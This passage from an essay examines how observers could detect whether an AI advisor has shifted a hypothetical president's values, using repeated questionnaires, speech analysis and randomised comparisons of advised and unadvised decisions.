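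Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and of the two patients so that people would not recognise the repeated pairs. They included pairs in which one patient could gain nothing from the transplant, and excluded sessions in which someone chose that patient. This left 404 people with at least three valid sessions.

On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient, and less so when some favoured each. The facts about each pair never changed, so new beliefs about the patients can't explain the reversals.

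A leader who answers each card once before and once after would disagree with herself more often than she departs from her usual answer, because either answer could be the unusual one. If she randomly departs from her usual answer 20 percent of the time, her two answers will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 percent of the time. If she departs from it 6 percent of the time, they will differ 11 percent of the time. Dolan might therefore change 5 to 13 of her 40 answers while her values stayed the same.

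The direction of the changes is more informative than their number, because drift would push most of them the same way, while random reversals should go both ways. If ten answers change at random, the chance that nine or more go in the same direction is about 2 percent. But this calculation assumes that Dolan originally approved and refused about equally often, on cards of similar difficulty. If she refused 36 of 40 strikes, nearly all her random reversals would be approvals, and she would appear to have become harsher.

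Keswani and colleagues also trained models to predict people's choices. An observer could use such a model to estimate what the earlier Dolan would have decided today. The models were less accurate for the 153 people who were inconsistent both in their repeated answers and in how much weight they seemed to give each fact. Compared with the 147 most consistent people, this group's error rates were 16 percentage points higher with models trained on one person's choices and 5 points higher with a language model trained on everyone's choices.

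For the inconsistent group, the predictions also got worse as people made more choices after the session used for training. The trend was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions. The decline happened within about two weeks, so a model of Dolan's first-month choices could be badly out of date after two years even if nobody had influenced her.

Some participants relied more and more on the one fact that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues could not tell whether these people had worked out what they thought or had become tired. The participants were ordinary people making hypothetical choices. A president who has thought about air strikes for months might be more consistent.

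### The smallest shift that one person's scores can show

A *reliable change* is a difference between two measurements of one person that is too large to be measurement noise. Researchers commonly test for it with an index that Jacobson and Truax published in 1991, as Chalmers and Campbell (2025) explain in *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index*. The calculation uses two numbers from a comparison group, the standard deviation of scores (SD) and the test's reliability (r). Reliability is 1 if scores contain no noise and 0 if they contain only noise.

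- Noise in one score = SD × √(1 − r)
- Noise in the difference between two scores = SD × √(2(1 − r))
- Threshold for a reliable change = 1.96 × SD × √(2(1 − r))

The 2 is there because both scores contain noise. If the assumptions hold, someone who hasn't changed will cross the threshold 5 percent of the time.

As an illustration, personal focus in Rahman and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of 0.84 before anyone used a chatbot. The reliability of a single form averaged 0.76, but that average is for the four groups of values, not personal focus itself.

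threshold = 1.96 × 0.84 × √(2 × 0.24) ≈ 1.14 points

If Dolan's score shifted by 0.4 points, about as much as the chatbot users' scores did, comparing one form from before with one from after would probably miss the change. To cross the threshold, her score would have to move by about the distance from the middle of the group to the 91st percentile.

Answering more forms helps because random errors partly cancel out. With n independent forms before and n after, the threshold shrinks by a factor of √n.

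| Forms before and after | Threshold (points) | Chance of detecting a 0.4-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 11% |
| 3 (the full questionnaire) | 0.66 | 22% |
| 17 | 0.28 | 81% |

Seventeen forms amount to nearly six full questionnaires, which Dolan could answer in under an hour. The main obstacle is that the errors have to be independent, so she would need to spread the sessions over weeks, far enough apart that she forgets her earlier answers and one bad week doesn't affect every session.

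Even these thresholds are probably too low. Rahman and colleagues estimated reliability from forms that people answered one after another, which leaves out week-to-week changes in mood. Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, cite simulations with normally distributed scores in which the index flagged between 5 and 34 percent of people who had not changed. They think part of the excess comes from measuring reliability by how well the items within one test agree, which usually gives a higher figure than retesting people later. Earlier studies found average retest correlations of about 0.65 for Schwartz's values, according to *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale*. Using that figure raises the threshold for one form from 1.14 to 1.38 points.

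A single threshold doesn't suit everyone either. Chalmers and Campbell say it tends to be too strict for people near the ends of a scale and too lax for those in the middle, so a moderate leader is more likely to cause a false alarm, and a leader with extreme values could change without anyone detecting it. People also differ in how consistent they are, as the kidney choices showed. Dolan's repeated baseline sessions would help because an examiner could estimate the noise from her own answers instead of other people's.

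Crossing the threshold is also weaker evidence of a real change than it sounds. *The reliability, validity and clinical utility*, a study of a questionnaire for stroke patients, interprets crossing it as a 95 percent likelihood that the change is not due to measurement error. But that likelihood also depends on how common real changes are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 leaders have shifted by 0.4 points and the rest haven't changed. Comparing one form from before with one from after would flag about 11 of the 100 and 45 of the other 900, so only about one in five of the flagged leaders would have changed.

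Testing many values produces more false alarms. If an examiner tests all 19 values every quarter for two years, that is 152 tests, and 5 percent of them, or seven or eight, will be false alarms. In any one quarter, the chance of at least one would be about 62 percent if the errors were independent. The alarms may also repeat, because every test uses the same baseline. If Dolan happened to score unusually high on tolerance in the baseline, she could appear less tolerant in every later quarter.

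A stricter threshold would prevent most false alarms, but to keep the chance of even one among 152 tests below 5 percent, the threshold in the example would have to rise to about 2.1 points. It is better to choose one or two scores in advance, such as concern for all people and control over others, and treat changes in any other score as a reason to look further.

### When the answers change their meaning

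These calculations assume that Dolan understands the questions the same way both times, but researchers who study patients have found that this isn't always true. Some people with life-threatening diseases report a stable or improving quality of life, a puzzle that Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*. One explanation is *response shift*, a change in what a person's ratings of themselves mean. For example, someone might rate their back pain as 5 out of 10, then suffer the much worse pain of a kidney stone and afterwards rate the same back pain as 3.

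In the 1970s, Robert Golembiewski, who studied change in organisations, distinguished three kinds of change that could explain a difference in ratings. All three could affect Dolan's rating, from 1 to 6, of her own concern for civilians.

| Kind of change | What happens | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | She cares less about civilians than before | Falls from 5 to 3 |
| Beta | She cares as much as before, but now compares herself with her generals | Rises from 5 to 6 |
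| Gamma | She no longer counts people who shelter insurgents as civilians | Stays at 5 |

Beta change could conceal real drift. If Dolan cared less about civilians but also judged herself by a lower standard, her rating might not change. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 interview studies, found that some patients similarly judged their health against that of people who were worse off.

Gamma change is harder to classify. Dolan could sincerely report that she cares about civilians as much as ever while no longer protecting villagers near the insurgents' camps. Her score would not show this change in her priorities, even though it is the one that matters most to those villagers.

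Sprangers and Schwartz (not the Schwartz who wrote the questionnaire) later described three causes of response shift. Recalibration corresponds to beta change and reconceptualization to gamma change. The third cause, reprioritization, is a change in how much different parts of life matter to someone. It makes a patient's quality of life harder to measure, but in a leader it is the change an observer is trying to detect.

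A *then-test* is one way to check for response shift. After the retest, Dolan would use her present understanding of the scale to rate how much she cared about civilians two years earlier. The difference between that rating and her retest rating should be free of recalibration. But people partly reconstruct their past from their present, and those who don't expect to have changed may remember always feeling as they do now. Her then-test answers can also be compared with the sealed baseline. If Dolan says she always accepted 20 deaths on the card, but the file shows her limit was four, she has changed without noticing or has forgotten what she used to think.

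Some statistical methods for detecting response shift require most people in a sample to change in the same way, so they can't be used on one leader. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* points out that apparent response shift in an individual may just reflect mood or measurement error. The cards partly solve this problem because a count of four deaths means the same thing two years later. They also need to describe the victims, since "four farmers who have never met an insurgent" leaves less room for a new definition than "four civilians".

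### How much values change without an advisor

Even a real change in Dolan's values may have nothing to do with her advisor. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and compared how each person ordered nine values at the beginning and end. The average correlation between the two orderings was 0.61, where 1 means the same order. It was 0.48 for millennials and 0.64 for baby-boomers. A quarter of participants had a correlation below 0.47.

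Much of this apparent change is probably noise. Leijen and colleagues compared people's relative positions on each value over time and found an average correlation of 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. If those positions had kept shifting steadily, the correlation after twelve years should have been far lower than after one. For a rough estimate, suppose that nobody really changed in the first year, so that the whole gap between 0.53 and 1 is noise. The variance of real change over the twelve years is then about 2 × (0.53 − 0.44) = 0.18, or a standard deviation of 0.42 on a scale where people's scores have a standard deviation of 1. Real changes over a decade would then be about as large as the brief shifts that followed a chatbot conversation.

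A new president may change faster than that. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites average retest correlations of 0.75 after six weeks and 0.56 after one to two years. The second figure comes from studies of people going through changes such as migration or parenthood. Taking office during a war is at least as great a change, but none of these studies followed heads of government, so nobody knows their normal rate of change.

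Values can also change after events such as terror attacks, though *Value incoherence precedes value change* notes that such changes may be brief and reversible. Retesting Dolan several months after a massacre would help distinguish a passing reaction from a lasting change.

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed two long-running German studies in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* and found that people's values kept changing in adulthood, but more slowly than in youth. As people aged, they gave less weight to power and achievement and more to security, tradition and concern for others. If Dolan became more concerned with security, age alone might explain it. A growing desire for power would be more suspicious because it would run against the usual trend.

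How important a value was to Dolan at the start also matters. Lake and colleagues tested 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, and found an average correlation of 0.55 between the two scores for each value. Among people who considered a value especially important, the correlation was 0.77. For controlling money and other resources, the correlation ranged from 0.25 among people who cared little about that value to 0.92 among those who cared a lot. If protecting all people fell from near the top of Dolan's list to the middle, ordinary fluctuation would be a less likely explanation than if she had never cared much about it.

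### Gaming, theft and refusal

A leader who knows that someone will compare her answers has reasons to distort them. Dolan might present herself as more merciful than she is in case the file leaks, and honest answers at the retest would then look like drift. Or she might claim from the start that she would accept 20 deaths on the card, so that nothing she did later could count as a change. She could also keep a copy of her answers and repeat them at the retest.

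Forced choices make it harder for a leader to look good on everything, and new cards make it harder to copy old answers. A leader who understands what the cards measure can still give misleading answers, so her examiner should also compare them with her early decisions. If she accepts 20 deaths on the card but refuses any real strike that would kill more than two people, the examiner should ask why.

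The baseline would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate Dolan, because it shows where her limits are, which choices she finds difficult and what reasons persuade her. In the Hong Kong experiment, each participant's first rating determined whether the chatbot argued for leniency or severity. A stolen baseline would reveal Dolan's starting position on many issues at once. Lake and colleagues' results suggest that the values she ranks lowest might be the easiest to change.

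The company that runs the advisor should therefore never hold the file, and Dolan should not show it to the advisor. She can encrypt it and divide the key among several custodians, so none of them can open it alone. The examiner can report only whether the chosen scores crossed their thresholds. These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, because every retest produces a newer profile that someone could steal.

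Many leaders will refuse to record their preferences. Trump would not tell reporters how he uses AI, and he seems unlikely to record his moral limits with a notary. Refusal isn't evidence of drift, because a leader whose values are stable also has good reasons to keep them secret. If insurgents learned that Dolan would accept four civilian deaths but not five, they could keep five civilians next to every commander. If she refuses, observers have to reconstruct a baseline from what she said and did before she had the advisor.

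## Reading change from speeches and public statements

Leaders who refuse to answer a questionnaire still talk in public almost every day. Political scientists have long used public statements to profile foreign leaders, and their methods can show an outsider whether a leader has started to speak differently and roughly when. They reveal much less about why her speech changed, or whether her private values changed too. The methods also depend on the words coming from the leader and her staff, but a chatbot may now have written some of them.

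To build a baseline for Dolan, an outsider would collect her statements from before she first used the advisor, noting each one's date, subject and audience and whether she was reading from a text. She started using the advisor in her first week in office, so the whole baseline dates from before her presidency. A president commands the military and talks about war differently from a candidate. If Dolan's statements later changed, the cause could be holding office or using the advisor, and an outsider couldn't tell which from her speeches.

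A leader who adopts an AI advisor in mid-term is easier to study. *Stability and Change in Belief Systems* (Renshon, 2008) uses a design that would suit such a case, comparing George W. Bush's foreign policy beliefs just before his presidency, in his nine months in office before the attacks of September 11, 2001, in the six months after them, and in his last year. The months in office before the attacks provide a baseline from someone who was already president, and the last year shows whether any change lasted.

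### From verbs to scores

Renshon measured Bush's *operational code*, his beliefs about what the political world is like and how best to act in it. Nathan Leites did the first such studies after the Second World War, to help the US government understand how the Bolsheviks negotiated. Early profiles depended heavily on their writers' judgement. *Systematic Procedures for Operational Code Analysis* (Walker, Schafer and Young, 1998) replaced much of that judgement with a system for scoring verbs.

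A coder goes through a speech looking for verbs that describe someone acting on someone else. For each one, the coder records whether the actor is the speaker's own side or another party, and how cooperative or hostile the act is.

| Score | Kind of act | How Dolan might put it |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | Reward | "We compensated the families" |
| +2 | Promise | "We will give the district a hospital" |
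| +1 | Appeal or support | "We support the ceasefire" |
| −1 | Oppose or resist | "We reject their demands" |
| −2 | Threaten | "We will destroy their camps" |
| −3 | Punish | "We bombed the camp" |

The coder then combines the scores into indices. Three of them matter most:

- View of others = share of other parties' acts that are cooperative − share that are hostile
- Own approach = the same calculation for acts by the speaker's own side
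- Control = acts by the speaker's own side ÷ all acts

Suppose Dolan's early speeches contain 200 verbs describing acts by her own side, 160 cooperative and 40 hostile. Her approach score is the cooperative share minus the hostile share, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two years later the split is 120 to 80, and her score is 0.2. With 200 verbs in each period, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above about 0.18, so a drop of 0.4 looks like a real change in how she talks. With 2,000 verbs in each, the threshold would be about 0.06. Both thresholds are too low, because verbs in the same speech tend to resemble each other.

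*The operational code approach to profiling political leaders* (Dyson and Parent, 2018) illustrates the coding with a sentence by Vladimir Putin: "We are using force against the bandits, not the people." The actor is Putin's own side and the act is a punishment, so the sentence scores −3. The score doesn't reflect the words "not the people", which concern whom he would spare. If Dolan stopped adding such qualifications when she talked about air strikes, her score wouldn't change, even though the omission might be the best clue in her speeches that she cared less about civilians. Anyone looking for value drift should also code what she says about the victims, preferably with coders who don't know the dates of the speeches.

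A president who bombs more will also mention more bombing, so her score for her own approach partly repeats what observers already know from her decisions. Like those decisions, the score can change because of her values, her beliefs or the circumstances.

### What a dated change can establish

Walker and colleagues first tried the system on President Jimmy Carter. They found that his view of the political world and his approach to it were consistent across issues for the first three years of his term. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, his views of the Soviet Union and of others showed statistically significant shifts, as did his approach to US–Soviet relations and other issues. His support for human rights remained steady.

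This pattern suggests that Carter changed his beliefs about the Soviet Union while keeping at least one of his values. It isn't conclusive, since a president can keep talking about human rights out of habit or to embarrass an opponent. But an analyst who reported only that Carter became more confrontational would have missed the distinction.

Some presidents' codes shift less than this. Walker, Schafer and Young (1999), in *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*, coded 12 speeches by George H. W. Bush and 8 by Bill Clinton. Both presidents talked somewhat less about making promises as their terms went on, and Bush took a darker view of the political world in 1991, the year of the Gulf War. The researchers considered these trends minor compared with Carter's. They tested many indices on few speeches, so some of the trends could be due to chance.

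Dyson and Parent coded their material with software, which let them analyze far more of it. They collected over a million words that Putin spoke on 13 foreign policy topics from the start of his presidency to the end of 2016. His view of the United States, the European Union and NATO averaged 0.54 before 2014 and 0.22 from 2014 to 2016. For comparison, leaders of major powers averaged 0.48 in their view of others, and a group of "rogue" leaders that included Saddam Hussein averaged 0.15.

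To date the shift more precisely, Dyson and Parent compared the 21 months before Russia's intervention in Ukraine with the 21 months after it. Putin's hostility toward NATO rose only after the intervention. They conclude that he used NATO's expansion to justify what he had already done. Dolan's speeches could mislead an observer in the same way. If she starts to speak coldly about villagers only after a strike has killed many of them, she may be defending her decision rather than revealing why she made it.

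The order of events can therefore rule out some causes. If Dolan's language had hardened before she first used the advisor, the advisor couldn't have started the change, but if it hardened afterwards, the advisor is one possible cause among several. The date of the change is also often vague. Dyson and Parent settled on year-long files because dividing the text by both topic and shorter periods would have left too few words in each file. With year-long files, an observer would get two measurements from two years of drift.

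A change of subject can also look like a change of mind. Putin is consistently much more hostile when he talks about terrorism than about other topics. Suppose Dolan's approach scores −0.5 when she discusses the insurgency and 0.8 on everything else, and neither score changes. If the insurgency accounts for 20 percent of her verbs in her first year, her overall score is 0.54. If it accounts for 60 percent in her third year, her overall score is 0.02. The analyst has to compare statements on the same topic and treat the growing attention to the war as a separate finding.

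### Traits, pronouns and filler words

Other methods analyze a leader's style. *Leadership trait analysis*, which the political scientist Margaret Hermann developed, uses word counts to estimate traits such as distrust of others, need for power and belief in one's ability to control events. Software estimates conceptual complexity, roughly how much nuance a leader sees, by comparing how often the leader uses words such as "possibility" and words such as "absolutely". Hermann considered these traits generally stable and expected even a major crisis to change them only temporarily. A lasting rise in Dolan's need for power would therefore deserve attention, particularly alongside her press bill.

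Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues (2014), in *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome*, looked for changes in language that speakers might not notice in themselves. They compared Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair, two British prime ministers with a reputation for hubris in office, with John Major, who had no such reputation. Blair said "I", "me" and "sure" more often the longer he was in office. Thatcher and Blair also used "we" more, relative to "I", than Major ever did, but they did so throughout their terms, so the ratio shows a difference between people, not necessarily a change in any of them. Blair's growing use of "I" would, if anything, have lowered his ratio.

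The researchers also measured entropy, which is higher when a speaker's words are less predictable. It fluctuated in all three leaders, but rose consistently in Thatcher and Blair during periods when observers thought they were behaving hubristically. Garrard and colleagues trace the first signs of Thatcher's hubris to the celebrations after the Falklands War. The signs subsided, possibly thanks to her deputy, William Whitelaw, and grew again after he resigned. Thatcher had no AI advisor, so winning a war or losing a frank colleague may be enough to change how a leader talks. An observer would have to rule out both before blaming Dolan's advisor for a similar change.

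Magyari, Pléh and colleagues (2022), in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, tested the pronoun measure on four Hungarian prime ministers. "We" made up 42 percent of Viktor Orbán's first-person pronouns in his first term and 57 percent in his second. For Ferenc Gyurcsány, the share rose from 23 to 54 percent. The counts are small, and Orbán's first-term figure, based on 57 pronouns, has a margin of error of at least 13 points either way. The change is also hard to interpret, because Orbán won a supermajority before his second term, and a leader with a larger party behind him has more reason to say "we".

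These measures are even less direct evidence of values than operational codes are. Dolan could say "we" twice as often and still require ten lives saved for each civilian killed. A change in style is a reason to examine what she says about particular choices, but can't replace that examination.

### Scripted and spontaneous speech

Researchers disagree about which words best reveal a leader's thinking. A prepared speech gives her considered view, without the slant of a reporter's question, but speechwriters contribute to it and it may be written to please an audience. Walker and colleagues accept this and treat a president's speeches as evidence of the whole administration's code. That is reasonable for predicting foreign policy but poor for detecting drift in one person, since Dolan's scores could change because she hired a new speechwriter.

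Dyson and Parent scored Putin's prepared remarks and his answers to questions separately before combining them. The prepared remarks were slightly more cooperative, probably because they included ceremonial welcomes for foreign guests. Even a difference this small could create a false trend if a leader gave many interviews in one year and mostly speeches in the next.

Magyari and colleagues used only short parliamentary remarks, such as one-minute replies and two-minute interventions, to avoid text written by speechwriters. Coutanche and Paulus (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of Popular Press Claims Regarding Linguistic Change*, used 48 unscripted Fox News interviews with Donald Trump from 2011 to 2017. They removed prepared statements and counted filler words, such as "um" and "basically", and vague nouns, such as "something", in the first 1,000 words he spoke in each interview. The combined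 count rose over the seven years and was already rising before he announced his candidacy in June 2015, so the stress of office can't have started the increase. Coutanche and Paulus emphasize that speech samples alone can't identify the cause, and that their counts don't measure mental ability.

Leaders perform for an audience even when they speak spontaneously in public. To support using public statements, Dyson and Parent cite research that compared Saddam Hussein's speeches with recordings of his private meetings. He was similarly hostile in both, though he saw more complexity in private. That is encouraging, but as a dictator he didn't have to win the next election. Dolan might talk tougher about the insurgents because her voters want her to, while her own limit stays at two civilian deaths. She might also keep expressing regret in public long after she has stopped feeling it.

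### When AI writes the words

AI writing tools can change how a speaker's opinions come across without changing the opinions themselves. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political proposals each, given as a rating, bullet points and a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph from either the rating, the bullet points or the participant's paragraph, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and in 63 percent of cases they preferred the AI version to their own.

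About 10,000 other people then rated both versions without being told that AI might be involved. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme with AI, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic, but 3.7 points less angry. Across 20 ratings, the distortion averaged 10.5 points when the model knew only the writer's numerical rating, and still averaged 4.8 when it rewrote the writer's full paragraph.

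In a second experiment with 669 writers, some saw pop-up warnings, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it, but they were generic and didn't show people how readers had judged their own paragraphs. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writers with more at stake may also edit more carefully. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't work either. Using specially trained software to choose among several drafts cut the exaggeration by more than half, but people liked the AI text less.

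If Dolan's office began drafting with AI in the week she took over, her speeches could become more extreme and more certain without any change in what she wanted. Leadership trait analysis seems especially vulnerable to this problem, because confident wording would lower her score for complexity. AI drafts could also hide a real change. If she grew angrier with the newspapers, a model that softens anger might keep it out of her speeches.

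An analyst could estimate the size of this effect by having several models rewrite Dolan's old speeches and scoring both versions. Röttger and colleagues measured readers' impressions, not how far a rewrite would move an operational code score. All three models distorted nearly every rating in the same direction, which makes a correction more feasible but means switching models wouldn't solve the problem. The analyst could also compare Dolan's scripted and unscripted words. If only the scripted ones changed, the drafts are the most likely explanation.

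The separation may not last. In just over half of the cases where people preferred the AI text, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words had. The experiments with biased autocomplete found that people can absorb a view while they write. Dolan might therefore read out an exaggerated version of her position, believe it was what she had always meant, and repeat it in interviews a few months later.

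Outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone used AI to prepare a speech. In November 2026, the Mail on Sunday published photographs that appeared to show an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, consulting ChatGPT on a train before Burnham addressed Welsh Labour in Cardiff. According to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026), the newspaper said the aide wanted to make the speech more emotive. The government said the aide had asked for comments on an existing draft and that the speech used none of ChatGPT's suggestions. It also said Burnham writes most of his own speeches, but it did not say who wrote this one. The public found out only because a fellow passenger took photographs. An analyst who had only the text of the speech would have had no reason to suspect that an aide had consulted ChatGPT, and even a leader may not know what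 aides have pasted into a chatbot.

### Words that are still usable

Speeches from before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, are the safest baseline. Finding later statements to compare them with is difficult.

Unscripted answers are probably the best evidence, especially answers to follow-up questions the leader couldn't have expected. The analyst should work from recordings, since staff can tidy an official transcript with AI. Journalists could run a crude retest by asking Dolan the same question every year, such as how many civilian deaths would make her call off a strike. She might refuse to answer or learn a stock reply, but a change in her answer would be easier to interpret than a change in an average over thousands of verbs.

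AI can also influence live speech. Dolan may rehearse with her advisor an hour before an interview and then reuse its words, as the chatbot users in Rahman and colleagues' experiment did. If she starts using a phrase the advisor often uses, she may only have picked up its wording, without any change in her values.

Handwritten notes are closer to a leader's private thinking than speeches are, but outsiders may wait decades for an archive to release them, and she may have copied sentences from a screen. Her corrections to other people's drafts would be harder to fake and more informative. If she used to write the number of dead villagers into every speech about the war, and now crosses it out when an aide includes it, then she, not a drafting tool, chose to remove it.

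## Comparing advised with unadvised decisions

Questionnaires and speeches can show that Dolan has changed, but not whether the advisor or two years of war changed her. To find out, an investigator needs to compare what she wants now with an estimate of what she would have wanted without the advisor (a *counterfactual comparison*). The estimate can come from what she was about to decide before she asked the advisor, from decisions she made without asking it, from other people, or from a model of her earlier choices.

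If Dolan's decisions differ when she consults the advisor, the advisor may not be the cause. Suppose she approves 70 percent of proposed harsh measures, such as air strikes and curfews, when she has consulted it, and 50 percent when she hasn't. The advisor may have made her harsher. But she may also consult it mostly about the worst attacks, when she would have approved harsh measures anyway.

### Deciding before asking

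One way around this is for Dolan to write down what she would do before she opens a chat. Psychologists use the same procedure to study advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's and can then revise their own. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Dolan might write that she would accept 4 civilian deaths in a particular strike. If the advisor then recommends a limit of 10 and she settles on 7, the weight is (7 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 0.5.

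*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39 percent of the way toward the advice. They moved 48 percent of the way when the advisor's description suggested high quality and 32 percent when it suggested low quality. When the description was neutral, they moved 35 percent of the way if the question had one correct answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55 percent if the answer was subjective or uncertain. No calculation can settle how many deaths a strike is worth, so Dolan may be more open to advice on that than on the size of an insurgent camp.

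These figures depend on how researchers calculate them. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants revised forecasts after seeing a recommendation. Fitting a statistical model to all the answers produced a weight of 0.55 for a personal AI system. The weight was 0.41 when the researchers instead calculated it for each forecast, left out cases where the advice was within five units of the first answer, and cut off values below 0 or above 1.

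The average weight a person gives to advice can also hide how they use it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites earlier research showing that someone with a middling weight may be moving partway toward the advice every time, or may be ignoring most advice and adopting the rest completely. If Dolan ignores the advisor on budgets and follows it completely on air strikes, her average could look unremarkable. The usual calculation also counts any move away from the advice as zero, so a leader whom the advisor provokes into the opposite view, as happened to some participants in the defence spending experiment, would appear not to have reacted.

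A more serious problem is that the weight of advice measures the effect of a single conversation, while drift builds up from one conversation to the next. Suppose Dolan considers similar strikes over two years and the advisor recommends the same limit each time.

| | Initial limit | Advice | Final limit | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 4 | 10 | 7 | 0.5 |
| After one year | 8 | 10 | 9 | 0.5 |
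| After two years | 10 | 10 | 10 | Undefined |

The weight Dolan gives the advice stays the same for a year, while her own initial answer doubles. By the end, she agrees with the advisor before asking, and the formula for the weight divides zero by zero. Researchers normally discard such cases. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how people with schizophrenia take advice, explains that when someone's first answer equals the advice, nobody can tell whether they kept their answer or followed the advice. The study excluded only about 2 percent of its answers for this reason. An analyst who applied the same rule to Dolan would discard the cases in which she had drifted furthest.

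The provisional answers are therefore more useful than the weights. If they move steadily toward what the advisor usually recommends, that is a sign of drift, although the war could push them in the same direction. They could also help estimate how much of each day's influence remains the next morning, which the experiments on chatbots did not establish. If Dolan moves from 4 to 7 on Monday and starts at 5 on a similar strike on Tuesday, about a third of Monday's shift remains. One pair of strikes would prove nothing, since no two are quite alike, but a few hundred pairs might give a usable average.

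Dolan has to write down her first answer before the advisor has framed the problem. If its morning note has already listed "three options for striking the commander", her first answer is to some extent the advisor's. The method also works best with numbers. Bailey and colleagues did not cover choices between different kinds of option, and for a yes-or-no decision the formula can give only 0 or 1, or no result when she and the advisor agree from the start. She could instead rate how inclined she is to approve, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Writing down a first answer may itself make her more reluctant to abandon it. That would reduce the advisor's influence, but the record then wouldn't show how she behaves when she doesn't keep one.

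### Withholding the advisor at random

In a stronger test, Dolan doesn't choose when to consult the advisor. Officers submit proposals that they can't change afterwards, and a clerk draws lots to decide whether Dolan may discuss each one with the advisor or only with her staff. Over many decisions, the two groups of proposals should be about equally difficult, so if she approves clearly more in one group, the advisor is the likely reason.

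At least one judge has worked under a similar rule. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) analyses preliminary data from a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm that scores the risk of releasing people before trial. The judge saw the algorithm's assessment in some randomly chosen cases and not in others. Seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, but there were tentative signs that it prevented some unnecessarily harsh decisions about women and led to stricter ones about men rated as risky. Opposite effects like these can cancel out in an average, so if the advisor made Dolan harsher toward the north and gentler toward the capital, her overall approval rate might not change.

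An investigator also has to decide what Dolan should use in place of the AI advisor. Without it, she would ask a general or an old friend, and they could influence her too. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants deciding on charitable donations talked with an AI chatbot, talked with another person, or received no advice. They judged the chatbot more convincing and more trustworthy than the human advisors, and it gave its opinion more often, but donations did not differ between the three groups. A similar design for Dolan would show whether the AI advisor influences her more than a human one does.

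The test can change the behaviour it measures. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that most research on how judges use algorithms treats a judge's willingness to follow a recommendation as a fixed trait, when the design of a trial affects it. If Dolan loses access to the advisor in one case out of ten, she may postpone those cases or decide them nervously. If she loses it in half of them, she may get used to working without it, and the trial would then reduce the influence it was meant to measure. One decision can also affect the next. After approving a strike on Monday with the advisor's help, she may refuse one on Tuesday because she feels she has approved enough for one week.

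Dolan's staff could also spoil the test. If an aide prepares the staff briefing with the same AI system, Dolan gets the advisor's framing even in the unadvised cases. Officers may also learn what she approves and change what they propose. If they bring her harsher plans as she becomes more willing to accept them, her approval rate could stay at 50 percent for two years while the strikes became steadily deadlier. Drawing lots keeps the advised and unadvised cases similar within a given month, but not from one year to the next. To allow comparison across years, former officers could rate how harsh each proposal is without knowing its date, or Dolan could answer the hypothetical cards from her baseline again.

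A president also makes few decisions compared with the number of people in a typical experiment. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates with and without the advisor. The factor 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For rates of 70 and 50 percent, n is about 91, so the test takes 182 decisions. If Dolan considers two harsh measures a week, that is 21 months.

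This assumes that decisions are independent, but proposals often come in batches. If she considers five strikes at a time as parts of one operation, and her answers within an operation have a correlation of 0.2, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 164 per group. Some decisions, such as how to respond to a missile attack, can't be part of the test because nobody should have to draw lots before making them.

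### When earlier advice carries over

Comparing advised with unadvised decisions might not reveal a president's drift, even if she made thousands of them, because of *carry-over*, the influence of earlier advice that persists in decisions made without the advisor. If two years of conversations have changed what Dolan values, the decisions she makes alone will reflect her new values too.

Suppose a leader would approve 50 percent of harsh measures if she had never used the advisor, and now approves 70 percent when she consults it. Her current approval rate without advice depends on how much of the 20-point effect carries over to decisions she makes alone.

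| Share of effect that carries over | Approval without advice | Gap | Decisions needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20 points | 91 |
| A quarter | 55% | 15 points | 160 |
| Half | 60% | 10 points | 353 |
| Three quarters | 65% | 5 points | 1,374 |
| All | 70% | 0 points | No number is enough |

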